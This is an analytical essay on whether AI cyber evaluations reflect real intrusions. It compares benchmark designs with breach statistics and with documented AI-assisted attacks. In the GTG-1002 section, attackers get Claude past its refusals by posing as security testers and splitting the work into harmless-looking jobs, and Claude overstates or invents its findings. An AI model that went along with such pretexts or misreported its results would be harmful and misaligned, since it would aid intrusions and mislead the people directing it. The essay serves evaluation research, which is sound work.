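# Do AI cyber evaluations represent real-world attacks, or a selection of easy cases?

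## What does it mean for a cyber evaluation to be representative?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use them to assess their models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run their own. Many readers take the scores as evidence of danger. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences. In a companion post, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

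The advice follows from the result only if the simulated network resembles, in the ways that matter, the networks that criminals and spies break into. Some critics suspect that evaluators choose cases that suit the models. Others worry that the tests may be harder than real attacks, since a real attacker can look for a weaker target. Both concerns are hard to judge without knowing what an attack consists of.

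### One intrusion, stage by stage

In March 2023 an attacker broke into Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pension schemes for more than 600 organisations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) includes a timeline that is exact to the minute in places.

At 07:52 on 22 March, a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file, a step security specialists call initial access. The file probably came from a web page that installed it without the employee's knowledge, and investigators found no sign of a phishing email. The attacker then ran two more programs on Capita's systems (execution): a trojan that steals passwords and a commercial tool for controlling machines remotely. The hidden channel for controlling such hostile code is called command and control.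 At 12:21 the attacker logged on with an account that had administrator rights over a whole domain, a centrally managed group of computers and accounts (privilege escalation). A day later, Capita's security software caught the trojan decrypting usernames and passwords stored in browsers (credential access).

Between 24 and 28 March the attacker mapped the network (discovery) and moved from machine to machine (lateral movement). On the afternoon of 29 March the attacker began copying data out of the network (exfiltration), taking about 975 gigabytes in total, including records on 6.6 million people. In the early hours of 31 March the attacker deployed ransomware and started a password reset that affected 59,359 accounts (impact).

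Capita's software raised a high-priority alert eight minutes after the first download. The company aimed to respond within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the computer, and by then the attacker had held an administrator account for more than two days. The regulator's summary of the case, ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), adds that the security team was understaffed and that Capita had not fixed a weakness in its administrator accounts despite at least three warnings. The timeline records no newly discovered software flaw. The defenders' slowness contributed to the outcome at least as much as the attacker's skill did.

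Other intrusions begin with a software flaw. The US cyber agency CISA (2025) described one in which the attackers got in through a published flaw in GeoServer, a program for serving map data. This was a one-day vulnerability, meaning a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about.

Analysts call the whole sequence, from choosing a target to reaching the goal, an attack chain. The defence company Lockheed Martin drew up a well-known version with seven stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, describes attackers' behaviour in finer detail, sorting it into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the reason for an action, or the "why" in the words of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Tactics*, and a technique is a method of achieving that aim. The October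 release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks. There were 14 tactics until April, when MITRE split "defense evasion" in two, according to the earlier release notes, also titled *Updates* (2026).

The catalogue is based on what defenders have observed in real incidents, but an entry shows only that somebody used a technique, not how often it is used. Attacks also don't necessarily follow the order of the tactics in MITRE's matrix. Command and control is near the end of the matrix, but in the Capita attack it came on the first morning.

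### What the tests measure

The easiest tests to run are knowledge questions, usually multiple choice, scored by the share of right answers. Evaluators can run thousands of them, but *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to write questions that reflect offensive work and that a model cannot have memorised. A high score shows that a model knows about attacks, but not that it can carry one out.

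Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) come from hacking competitions. The model gets a small target system and has to find a hidden string, the flag, by exploiting a weakness that the designers put there. AISI's suite has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The score is the average success rate within a tier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026. This score measures isolated skills and is averaged over five attempts with a fixed allowance of computation.

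Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws from real software, which is a clear improvement over puzzles. In CyberGym, one of the best known, the model receives a description of a vulnerability and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. But the description reveals what to look for, and many published flaws also have public solutions. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of public solutions by using flaws for which no specific solution was public.

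A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt many steps in a row. In a talk, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI said the institute moved towards ranges because CTFs lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). In The Last Ones, an AISI range, the model has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. A range therefore yields two different scores. Mythos Preview completed all of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The average measures partial progress, which in a real intrusion may be worth a great deal to the attacker or nothing.

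Studies of people measure uplift, which is the difference in performance between people who do a task with the model and comparable people who do the same task without it. The benchmark suite *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) included such a study. AISI's December test did not measure help to a human attacker.

These scores depend on the model, the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) and the budget. Evaluators choose the scaffold and the budget, so the same model can score higher under a different setup. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving on the ranges at the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

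### Representative of what?

A cyber evaluation is representative to the extent that the mix and difficulty of its tasks match those of a stated set of real attacks, called the target population. The population needs to be stated because the same evaluation can represent one population well and another badly.

Evaluators cannot draw tasks directly from the population, so they work from a sampling frame, a list or dataset of cases that always leaves some out. A regulator learns of breaches that companies report, a security firm sees attacks on the clients who call it in, and an AI developer can watch only its own users. Even the Capita timeline comes from a penalty notice that was issued because the theft was huge, and there would have been no notice if the intruder had given up on the first afternoon.

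Representativeness also depends on the weights, which set how much each kind of attack counts. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the target population, and the model succeeds at it with probability *p*ₖ, the overall success rate is the sum of *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ. A benchmark that counts every task once also has weights, but they depend on how many tasks of each kind its designers chose to write, for example twelve cryptography puzzles and two on lateral movement.

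People arguing about AI and hacking refer to three different target populations, often without naming them. One is all intrusions, regardless of who carries them out or what tools they use.

Another population is the intrusions in which attackers used AI. It includes AI-assisted attacks, where people use a model for some steps, and AI-run attacks, where the model chooses and carries out most of them. In its October release, MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to its list of campaigns. This population is hard to count because defenders see the commands but usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that incident reports rarely support a confident judgement that AI caused a trend.

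The remaining population is the attacks that a new model would make possible, and there are no records of these. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is that models could lower the cost of attacks. Finding a zero-day vulnerability can take an expert months, which deters most attackers. If a model does much of the work, attackers who could never afford this method may start using it. The model being tested would then change the mix of attacks.

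People who argue about whether cyber evaluations are representative often have different attacks in mind. The objection that ordinary intrusions seldom need a new exploit is about all intrusions, while an evaluator's report that a model can write one is about attacks that may not have happened yet, so both can be right.

The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues is one of the more careful attempts to tie tests to real attacks, and it draws on all three populations. The team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of significant incidents. It then chose seven attack types, from phishing to zero-day attacks, favouring those that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. "Common" refers to all intrusions, the 12,000 attempts to attackers already using AI, and "likely to benefit" to what a better model would bring. This blend suits the framework's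 purpose of telling defenders where to look, but it is hard to interpret as a sample. The team derived weights from how common each technique is, but its headline result, that a model now long out of date solved 11 of 50 tasks, counts every task equally.

### Testing a ceiling and estimating risk

How representative an evaluation needs to be depends on how its score is used. Some tests aim to find the hardest thing a model can do. AISI built its December range, Zero Energy, with this aim. It expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Such a test would be worse if it mirrored typical attacks, because those may be too easy to separate one strong model from another. But it does need to be hard in ways that attackers encounter, because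 otherwise it measures skill at puzzles.

Success on such a test sets a lower bound on a model's capability. AISI words its findings that way, saying Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had access. Failure is much weaker evidence of a model's limits, because the model might have succeeded with a bigger budget, a better scaffold, or a human partner, who could easily get it past the point where it got stuck.

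An estimate of expected harm needs representative weights because it depends on the number of attempts, the chance of success and the resulting damage for each kind of attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, divide risk analysis into identifying a hazard, estimating its frequency and estimating its consequences. They argue that a benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate its frequency, but doesn't show whether attackers will adopt the AI tool or what they would gain from it.

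Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Language models could write persuasive phishing emails early on, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023. Another monitoring group saw attacks fall suddenly when a free supplier of web addresses shut down. Writing the emails was probably never the obstacle for phishers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that the figures are old and that adoption may just have been slow, but the reasoning applies to any single step in an attack. Making a step easier increases harm only to the extent that the step was holding attackers back.

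AISI makes the same distinction about its own results. In a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute says an attacker would still have to gain initial access, get around the safeguards on public models, and evade or outrun a security team. So a sound test of the most a model can do can become a misleading risk estimate if a reader takes it to show that attacks will happen, and how often.

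### Four claims inside "cherry-picked easy cases"

The complaint that evaluators cherry-pick easy cases combines four separate claims. Each needs different evidence to settle it, and one can be true of a test even if the other three are not.

An evaluation can be unrepresentative because its mix of tasks differs from that of real attacks. Sorting the tasks by ATT&CK tactic and comparing their shares with those in incident records can reveal this. Lukošiūtė and Swanda sorted their own set of 100 questions to AI assistants by tactic and found none on initial access or lateral movement, two of the stages on which the Capita attack depended. The wrong mix could also make a model look less dangerous than it is, for example if the suite contains too much exotic cryptography.

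The claim that *the tasks are too easy* means that they are easier than the same steps in a real network, because of which defences are running or whether a way in exists at all. *PACEbench* (2025) calls one common shortcut the "assumption of guilt", in which the test presumes that the target is vulnerable, whereas a real attacker does not know which machines, if any, have a flaw. Zero Energy avoided this shortcut because it had no deliberately planted route. It also had no human defenders, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that useful assessments now probably need them. How much their absence distorts a result depends on which organisations the evaluation is meant to represent, since some real defenders are slow to act. Capita's, for example, took 58 hours to respond effectively.

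A test can leave out the hard steps of an attack by starting after them or stopping before them. Readers can check for this by comparing the test's first and last steps with a full attack chain. Zero Energy's designers meant the models to start outside the protected network, but a configuration error let the models reach internal systems directly. The test's goal was administrative control of one domain. The Capita attacker had roughly that level of control by lunchtime on the first day, before searching for data, stealing it and deploying ransomware.

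Evaluations also leave out steps when they test each subtask alone, because they don't show whether the model can combine the subtasks. *CyScenarioBench*, from the testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they must sequence them or recover from their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate risk. That seems backwards, because a test that hides failures would normally make a model look more capable than it is.

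The claim that only successes get published can be checked by asking for the results of every attempt, model and range. It has little force against AISI on the two ranges described here. AISI published the seven incomplete attempts on The Last Ones as well as the three complete ones, and said that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. It also reported that Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, built around industrial control systems, and got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part before reaching the industrial equipment.

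## What do real intrusions look like in defenders' records?

To judge whether a test suite has the wrong mix of tasks, we need a record of what attackers do. Verizon, an American telecoms company that also investigates breaches, publishes one of the broadest, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). It pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and the firms that victims call in after an attack. It covers more than 31,000 incidents, meaning events that harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, in which someone without permission definitely obtained data. Most of the report's percentages are shares of breaches, so they exclude intruders who got in but took no data.

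The cases date from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, according to the report's description of its dataset and its appendix on method. The introduction gives "Oct 2024 through Nov 2025", which looks like a mistake.

| Finding | Share (year before) | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability | 31% (20%) | 20,023 breaches, leaving out staff errors and insiders' misuse of their access |
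| Attackers first got in by abusing credentials | 13% (22%) | The same breaches |
| Human element | 62% (60%) | All breaches |
| Third party involved | 48% (30%) | All breaches |
| Ransomware | 48% (44%) | All breaches with a known type of action (19,550) |

One breach can count in several rows. Verizon also lists phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) among the ways attackers first get in. Pretexting means talking someone into a mistake with an invented story, often over the phone.

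The figure for credentials covers only the first step of a breach. When Verizon counts credential abuse at any point in a breach, the share is 39%, higher than for any other method in that comparison. The two figures can differ because intruders may get in another way and abuse credentials later. In the Capita attack, a malicious download came first, and the intruder was using an administrator account a few hours later.

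The 62% of breaches with a "human element" include any to which people contributed unintentionally. Only 21% of breaches involved a social attack such as phishing.

The third-party figure covers breaches in which a supplier sold the victim flawed software, stored the victim's data, or had a connection into the victim's network. Verizon notes that most of its individual exploited vulnerabilities count as flawed software. The 31% and the 48% therefore include many of the same breaches, and some of the jump in third-party involvement probably reflects the jump in exploitation.

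Verizon's report has less on what attackers do once inside, but it includes one change that matters for test design. In the breaches Verizon calls system intrusion, about 60% of the total, the prevalence of remote-management software used by attackers grew by 240% in a year, while that of purpose-built backdoors and control channels fell by 27%. Administrators use the same remote-management software, so defenders find it harder to tell an attacker's use of it from ordinary work.

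How attackers first get in also varies by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 38% of initial access at manufacturers and 20% in healthcare to exploited vulnerabilities, though it warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between sectors.

### Incidents the British government handled

The latest annual review from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. In that year the centre received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks. It gave support in 337 cases and counted 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

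In 88% of incidents at large organisations, attackers first got in by exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts, or exploiting remote services. This figure combines all four routes, so it doesn't show whether software flaws or people were the main way in.

Overall, the review finds that most successful attacks still use familiar weaknesses, and that even many attacks by states do. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade body, reports that state-linked intruders often used flaws for which a patch was available but not yet applied.

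The number of serious incidents varies widely from year to year. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives 89 nationally significant incidents in one year and 204 in the next. The count then fell to 80 in a year when total reports rose by 6%. The fall could mean fewer serious attacks or a change in which cases the centre takes on, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

### Why Mandiant's shares differ

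*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent investigating targeted attacks in 2025. Its percentages are shares of the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 16% | 6% |
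| Pretexting (Mandiant: voice phishing) | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Foothold left by another attacker | no separate figure | 10% |
| Compromised or malicious website | no separate figure | 8% |
| Insider | left out | 6% |
| Compromised third party | measured separately | 5% |

The remaining 13% of Mandiant's cases fall under "other".

Mandiant and Verizon report nearly the same share for exploits but differ on almost everything else, partly because they sort cases differently. Mandiant has a category for "prior compromise", in which one group breaks in and hands its access to another, sometimes in under 30 seconds. Verizon has no such category among its main routes, so it might count a similar case as phishing or credential abuse, depending on what the first group did. Mandiant also counts insiders, most of them North Korean IT workers, whereas Verizon excludes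 insider misuse from this calculation. Removing insiders from Mandiant's total would raise its share for exploits to 34%.

The reports also count different things. Mandiant counts investigations that clients asked for. Verizon adds publicly disclosed cases and now collects data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, so a single campaign can add many victims to its total.

### How a case gets into the records

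In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take the 48% figure for ransomware as an organisation's chance of suffering it. A case enters the dataset only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, the record was detailed enough, and a contributor had access to it. Each of these conditions excludes some cases in a non-random way.

The first condition removes failed attacks from the records. Suppose attackers try phishing 1,000 times and succeed in 1% of attempts, and try exploits 100 times and succeed in 10%. Each method produces ten breaches, so the two look equally common in the records. A method's share of breaches reflects how often attackers try it multiplied by how often it works, and we can't work out either number from the share alone. This seriously limits comparisons between a model's success rate and a human attacker's.

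The records also omit intrusions that nobody detected. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days overall, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers. Ransomware gangs announce themselves because they want payment, while spies try to stay hidden, so the records probably contain too much ransomware and too little espionage. Verizon says ransomware may be overrepresented because samples are so plentiful.

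Some of those samples come from the criminals. Verizon compared the victims that ransomware groups advertise with payments into the groups' cryptocurrency wallets. For the median group, about 9% of advertised victims had paid, compared with 31% of victims in Verizon's separate data on ransom cases. Verizon suspects that the groups pad their lists with old or invented breaches. But victims who pay quickly may never appear on the lists, which would also lower the share that paid.

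The share of intrusions linked to states depends heavily on whose cases are counted. Verizon links close to 15% of breaches to state-affiliated attackers. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, in the year to May 2026, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the centre believed about 75% of them had links to states. Both figures could be accurate, because a government agency concentrates on the targets that interest foreign governments.

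ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* (2026) reports that phishing hit 38% of businesses in the British government's 2025/26 survey, while ransomware hit 1%. The survey covers attacks that organisations noticed as well as breaches, so it includes many minor events that no investigator would ever see. Ransomware is much more prominent among confirmed data thefts.

A large sample does not fix these problems. Verizon reports a random error for breaches of 0.9 percentage points at best, but random error measures only chance variation in sampling. If exploits began 60% of unrecorded intrusions, they would account for more than half of all intrusions once unrecorded intrusions outnumbered recorded ones by about two to one, which may well be the case. Verizon calls its data a convenience sample and does not claim that its findings represent all breaches.

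Changes in categories also complicate comparisons between years. This year, Verizon added pretexting to its list of initial access methods. Without that change, credential abuse would have been 16% instead of 13%, so a third of its apparent fall comes from relabelling. Mandiant's share for email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in the year it refined its phishing categories to separate email from live conversation, while Verizon's phishing share did not change.

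The rise in exploitation from 20% to 31% may be partly due to how Verizon gathers cases. It added contributors and expanded its bulk collection in a year when extortionists attacked many organisations through a single flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program for running company finances and operations. Mandiant has ranked exploits first for six years, so Verizon's headline finding that they have now overtaken credentials may reflect its dataset as much as any change in how attackers operate.

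The records are also mostly older than the models. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025, before AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, and only the last few months of the NCSC's year follow the first of those tests. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, which makes AI an unlikely explanation for the rise in exploitation. All three organisations describe attackers using AI, mainly to speed up familiar methods, but the shares they report are best read as a baseline from before the strongest current models.

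### Comparisons that survive

There is good evidence that attackers often get in by exploiting vulnerabilities. Verizon and Mandiant both attribute nearly a third of cases to this, and the NCSC lists it among the four main routes. Mandiant isn't on Verizon's list of contributors, so their agreement lends the finding some support, although the biggest campaigns may appear in both datasets. Tests that ask a model to exploit a flaw in internet-facing software therefore cover something attackers commonly do.

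It is less clear whether the flaw needs to be new. Verizon looked at 991 vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers exploited nearly half of them almost every day, and about 80% of that group had been public since before 2024. But the flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. The SAP case suggests that both findings can be true because other attackers can use a zero-day once it is public. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the company issued a patch in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards.

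A test suite with no phishing and no stolen credentials leaves out a large part of real attacks. Verizon, Mandiant and the NCSC all list both routes, even though they select their cases in very different ways, and phishing is also the most common attack in the government survey. The exact proportions are less reliable. A change of definition could easily account for the gap between 9% and 13% for stolen credentials, so a test designer who matched either figure to the nearest point would be reproducing an arbitrary choice of classification.

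Comparisons within one dataset and one year are more reliable than comparisons across them. Verizon reports that credentials were the first step in 13% of breaches and played a part at some point in 39%. Both figures come from the same kind of breaches, sorted by the same rules. Missing cases could shift both numbers, but they would have to be very unusual to overturn the conclusion that credentials matter more over a whole attack than at its start. This is a good reason to test whether models can find and use passwords once inside a network.

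Difficulty is hardest to compare, because the records classify steps by type and seldom describe how hard they were. The nearest substitute is data on patching. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on their systems that were listed in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. In a larger set of scans from the security company Qualys, 35% of such flaws were still open four weeks after detection.

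These organisations all scan their systems for flaws, so they are probably more careful than average. An old, unpatched vulnerability is therefore quite realistic in a test network. The patching data do not show whether an attacker could have reached those flaws from outside, or how quickly anyone would have noticed the attempt.

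## Are the known AI-assisted attacks typical?

Breach records seldom indicate whether the attacker used AI. Most public knowledge of AI use in real attacks comes from AI developers' reports on accounts they have banned, researchers' analyses of malware, and warnings from government agencies. A test modelled on these cases would represent AI-enabled attacks in general only if the cases are typical.

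### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

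The attackers had built a scaffold that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also got around Claude's training to refuse such work by telling it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

A person began each campaign by entering a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one and checked that the code would work. It then wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and worked out which systems they gave access to, while people reviewed the credentials and authorised their use on sensitive systems. Claude also searched the victims' databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and a person approved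 what to take.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis from Anthropic, gives more detail on the break-ins. Claude used a flaw in a public web server to reach a victim's internal cloud systems, found keys there, and used them to move from system to system. It also adapted when it came across unexpected infrastructure. Cyber ranges are meant to reproduce this kind of long sequence.

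Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but does not say what unit it counted in. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Measured by time, people's share of the work in these examples was probably around 4%. The AI ran the attack, but people directed it by choosing every target and approving each major escalation, so their share of the most important decisions was far larger. Anthropic also infers autonomy from the pace, which reached several operations per second. A person could not type requests that fast, but an ordinary script could send them.

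Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An intruder has no equivalent of the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task, which shows immediately whether the model has succeeded.

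Outside researchers complained that the report left too much out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that it included no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as hostile network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can search for in their own systems. The report also names no victims, gives no exact number of breaches and does not explain the evidence for Chinese involvement. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he could not believe attackers were getting so much out of models that frustrate everyone else.

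These gaps prevent outsiders from confirming the account, but they do less to show that it is wrong. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and says it shares technical indicators with government and industry partners, and it may have withheld other details to protect victims. If it had only wanted to advertise its model, it would have had little reason to report that the model made up results.

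### LameHug

Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described a much simpler use of AI in July 2025. Malware called LameHug had reached Ukrainian government bodies as an attachment to emails from a hijacked account. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence.

Once it was running, LameHug used prompts the attackers had written in advance to request commands from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, through a public hosting service. The commands were meant to list details of the infected computer and copy documents from common folders, and the malware ran whatever Qwen returned. The model did not choose the target, find a way in or decide what to do next.

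AI contributed little to this attack, since an ordinary script could have done the same job. The attackers may have used AI because they hoped freshly written commands would be harder for security software to recognise, or they may just have been experimenting.

The AI did much more in one case than in the other, but both were espionage and investigators linked both to states. LameHug attracted attention as the first known malware to query a language model during an attack, and GTG-1002 as the first large campaign that an AI mostly carried out. Being first is a good reason to publicise a case, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

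### What hundreds of banned accounts show

Verizon's 2026 report gives a broader count. It found that the median threat actor researched or used AI help in 15 documented techniques, and some did so in 40 or 50. These figures come from a single AI company's records, so they don't describe attackers in general. The security blogger jcmunera (2026) notes that the records cover 793 actors who used Claude between March 2025 and February 2026 and against whom Anthropic took action for breaking its rules. Guru and colleagues extended the data by a month, to 832 accounts, and got a median of 16 techniques.

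Those 832 are only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in that time. Guru and colleagues chose them because their records were detailed enough to sort by ATT&CK technique, so accounts with only a few requests are probably missing, which would push the median up. "Researched or used" also covers both a person who asked for help with malware but never sent it to anyone and a person who used it to steal from a bank. The median therefore measures the breadth of people's requests, not how many attacks took place.

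The data are more informative about which parts of an attack people want help with.

| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30% |
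| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

One account can appear in several rows. Most of these people were preparing tools, and only 54 used Claude for lateral movement. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7% of the dataset's 13,873 observations. GTG-1002, in contrast, used Claude for most of these later stages.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, and they call it the highest-risk actor Anthropic had seen. According to jcmunera, fewer than 1% of the 793 actors in Verizon's version were rated high or critical. So the actor behind the most famous AI-run attack was extreme even among those Anthropic caught. GTG-1002 stood out for its scaffold, which allowed Claude to carry out one step after another, and not for the number of techniques it used. It used 30, and several low-risk accounts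 used more.

Anthropic devised the score, which depends partly on Claude's grading of each actor's technical skill. But when Guru and colleagues removed the skill component, the top six actors stayed in the same order, so GTG-1002's place at the top does not seem to depend on it.

The typical account may be changing. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests for help finding accounts inside a network became more common, while requests for help with phishing and developing tools became less common. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase, in which case the earlier figures left out some of the riskier users.

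### Why "nothing new" is a narrow finding

Verizon also checked whether AI was leading attackers to unusual methods. The median observation of AI-assisted malware development involved a technique that 55 known malware examples already used. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI's main effect is "currently operational" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026), meaning that it automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

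The NCSC came to a similar view from incidents it had observed in Britain. According to techUK, none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. The agreement gives this view some support, because the NCSC starts from attacks while Anthropic starts from user accounts.

Neither finding measures how often attackers use AI, however. Attackers could use AI to hit many more targets without using any new techniques. The classification also makes new behaviour hard to see. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but, as Guru and colleagues point out, the catalogue has no entry for an AI that chains the stages of an attack together by itself. A count of techniques would therefore have missed what made GTG-1002 unusual.

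The findings are also somewhat old. Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete because AI was advancing so fast, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. The NCSC's reporting year ended just as a different kind of attack was beginning to spread.

### The agentic attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program that uses several AI agents to probe computer systems for weaknesses. It was meant for authorised security testing. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. The FBI warned on 13 November that various attackers had used it against organisations around the world since at least August, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports. The developer took down the original in October,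 but copies still circulate.

According to the FBI, some of these intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The Capita attacker took about four and a half hours just to get from the first malicious download to an administrator's account. The comparison is loose because the FBI's figure describes the fastest cases and Capita is a single case. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

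Britain saw the same trend. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) quotes an NCSC statement describing a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had breached systems or knocked services offline. In its earlier assessment of the threat to 2027, the agency had judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would enable a wider range of attackers to break into systems.

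The attacks exploit basic weaknesses, which the NCSC's guidance of 24 November lists as default or leaked passwords, badly configured infrastructure and poorly protected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers were not using known software flaws, let alone new ones. The FBI adds that ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that get little attention from security staff, such as supplier portals and old services left running.

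These attacks are probably closer to the ordinary AI-run attack of late 2026 than GTG-1002 is. They need less skill, and attackers can use cheap models and choose easy targets. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. That would be around 13 a day, whereas GTG-1002 breached a handful of its 30 targets. But the figure comes from one company, and a "breach" could mean anything from a single exposed account to control of a whole network.

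Other ARTEX numbers are also easy to misread. Several news reports said attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) explains that the figure refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet but did not establish how many belonged to criminals. Infrawatch, a company that tracks internet infrastructure, counted 10,848 services on 8,105 machines, but its total covers several programs of this kind, all of which have legitimate uses.

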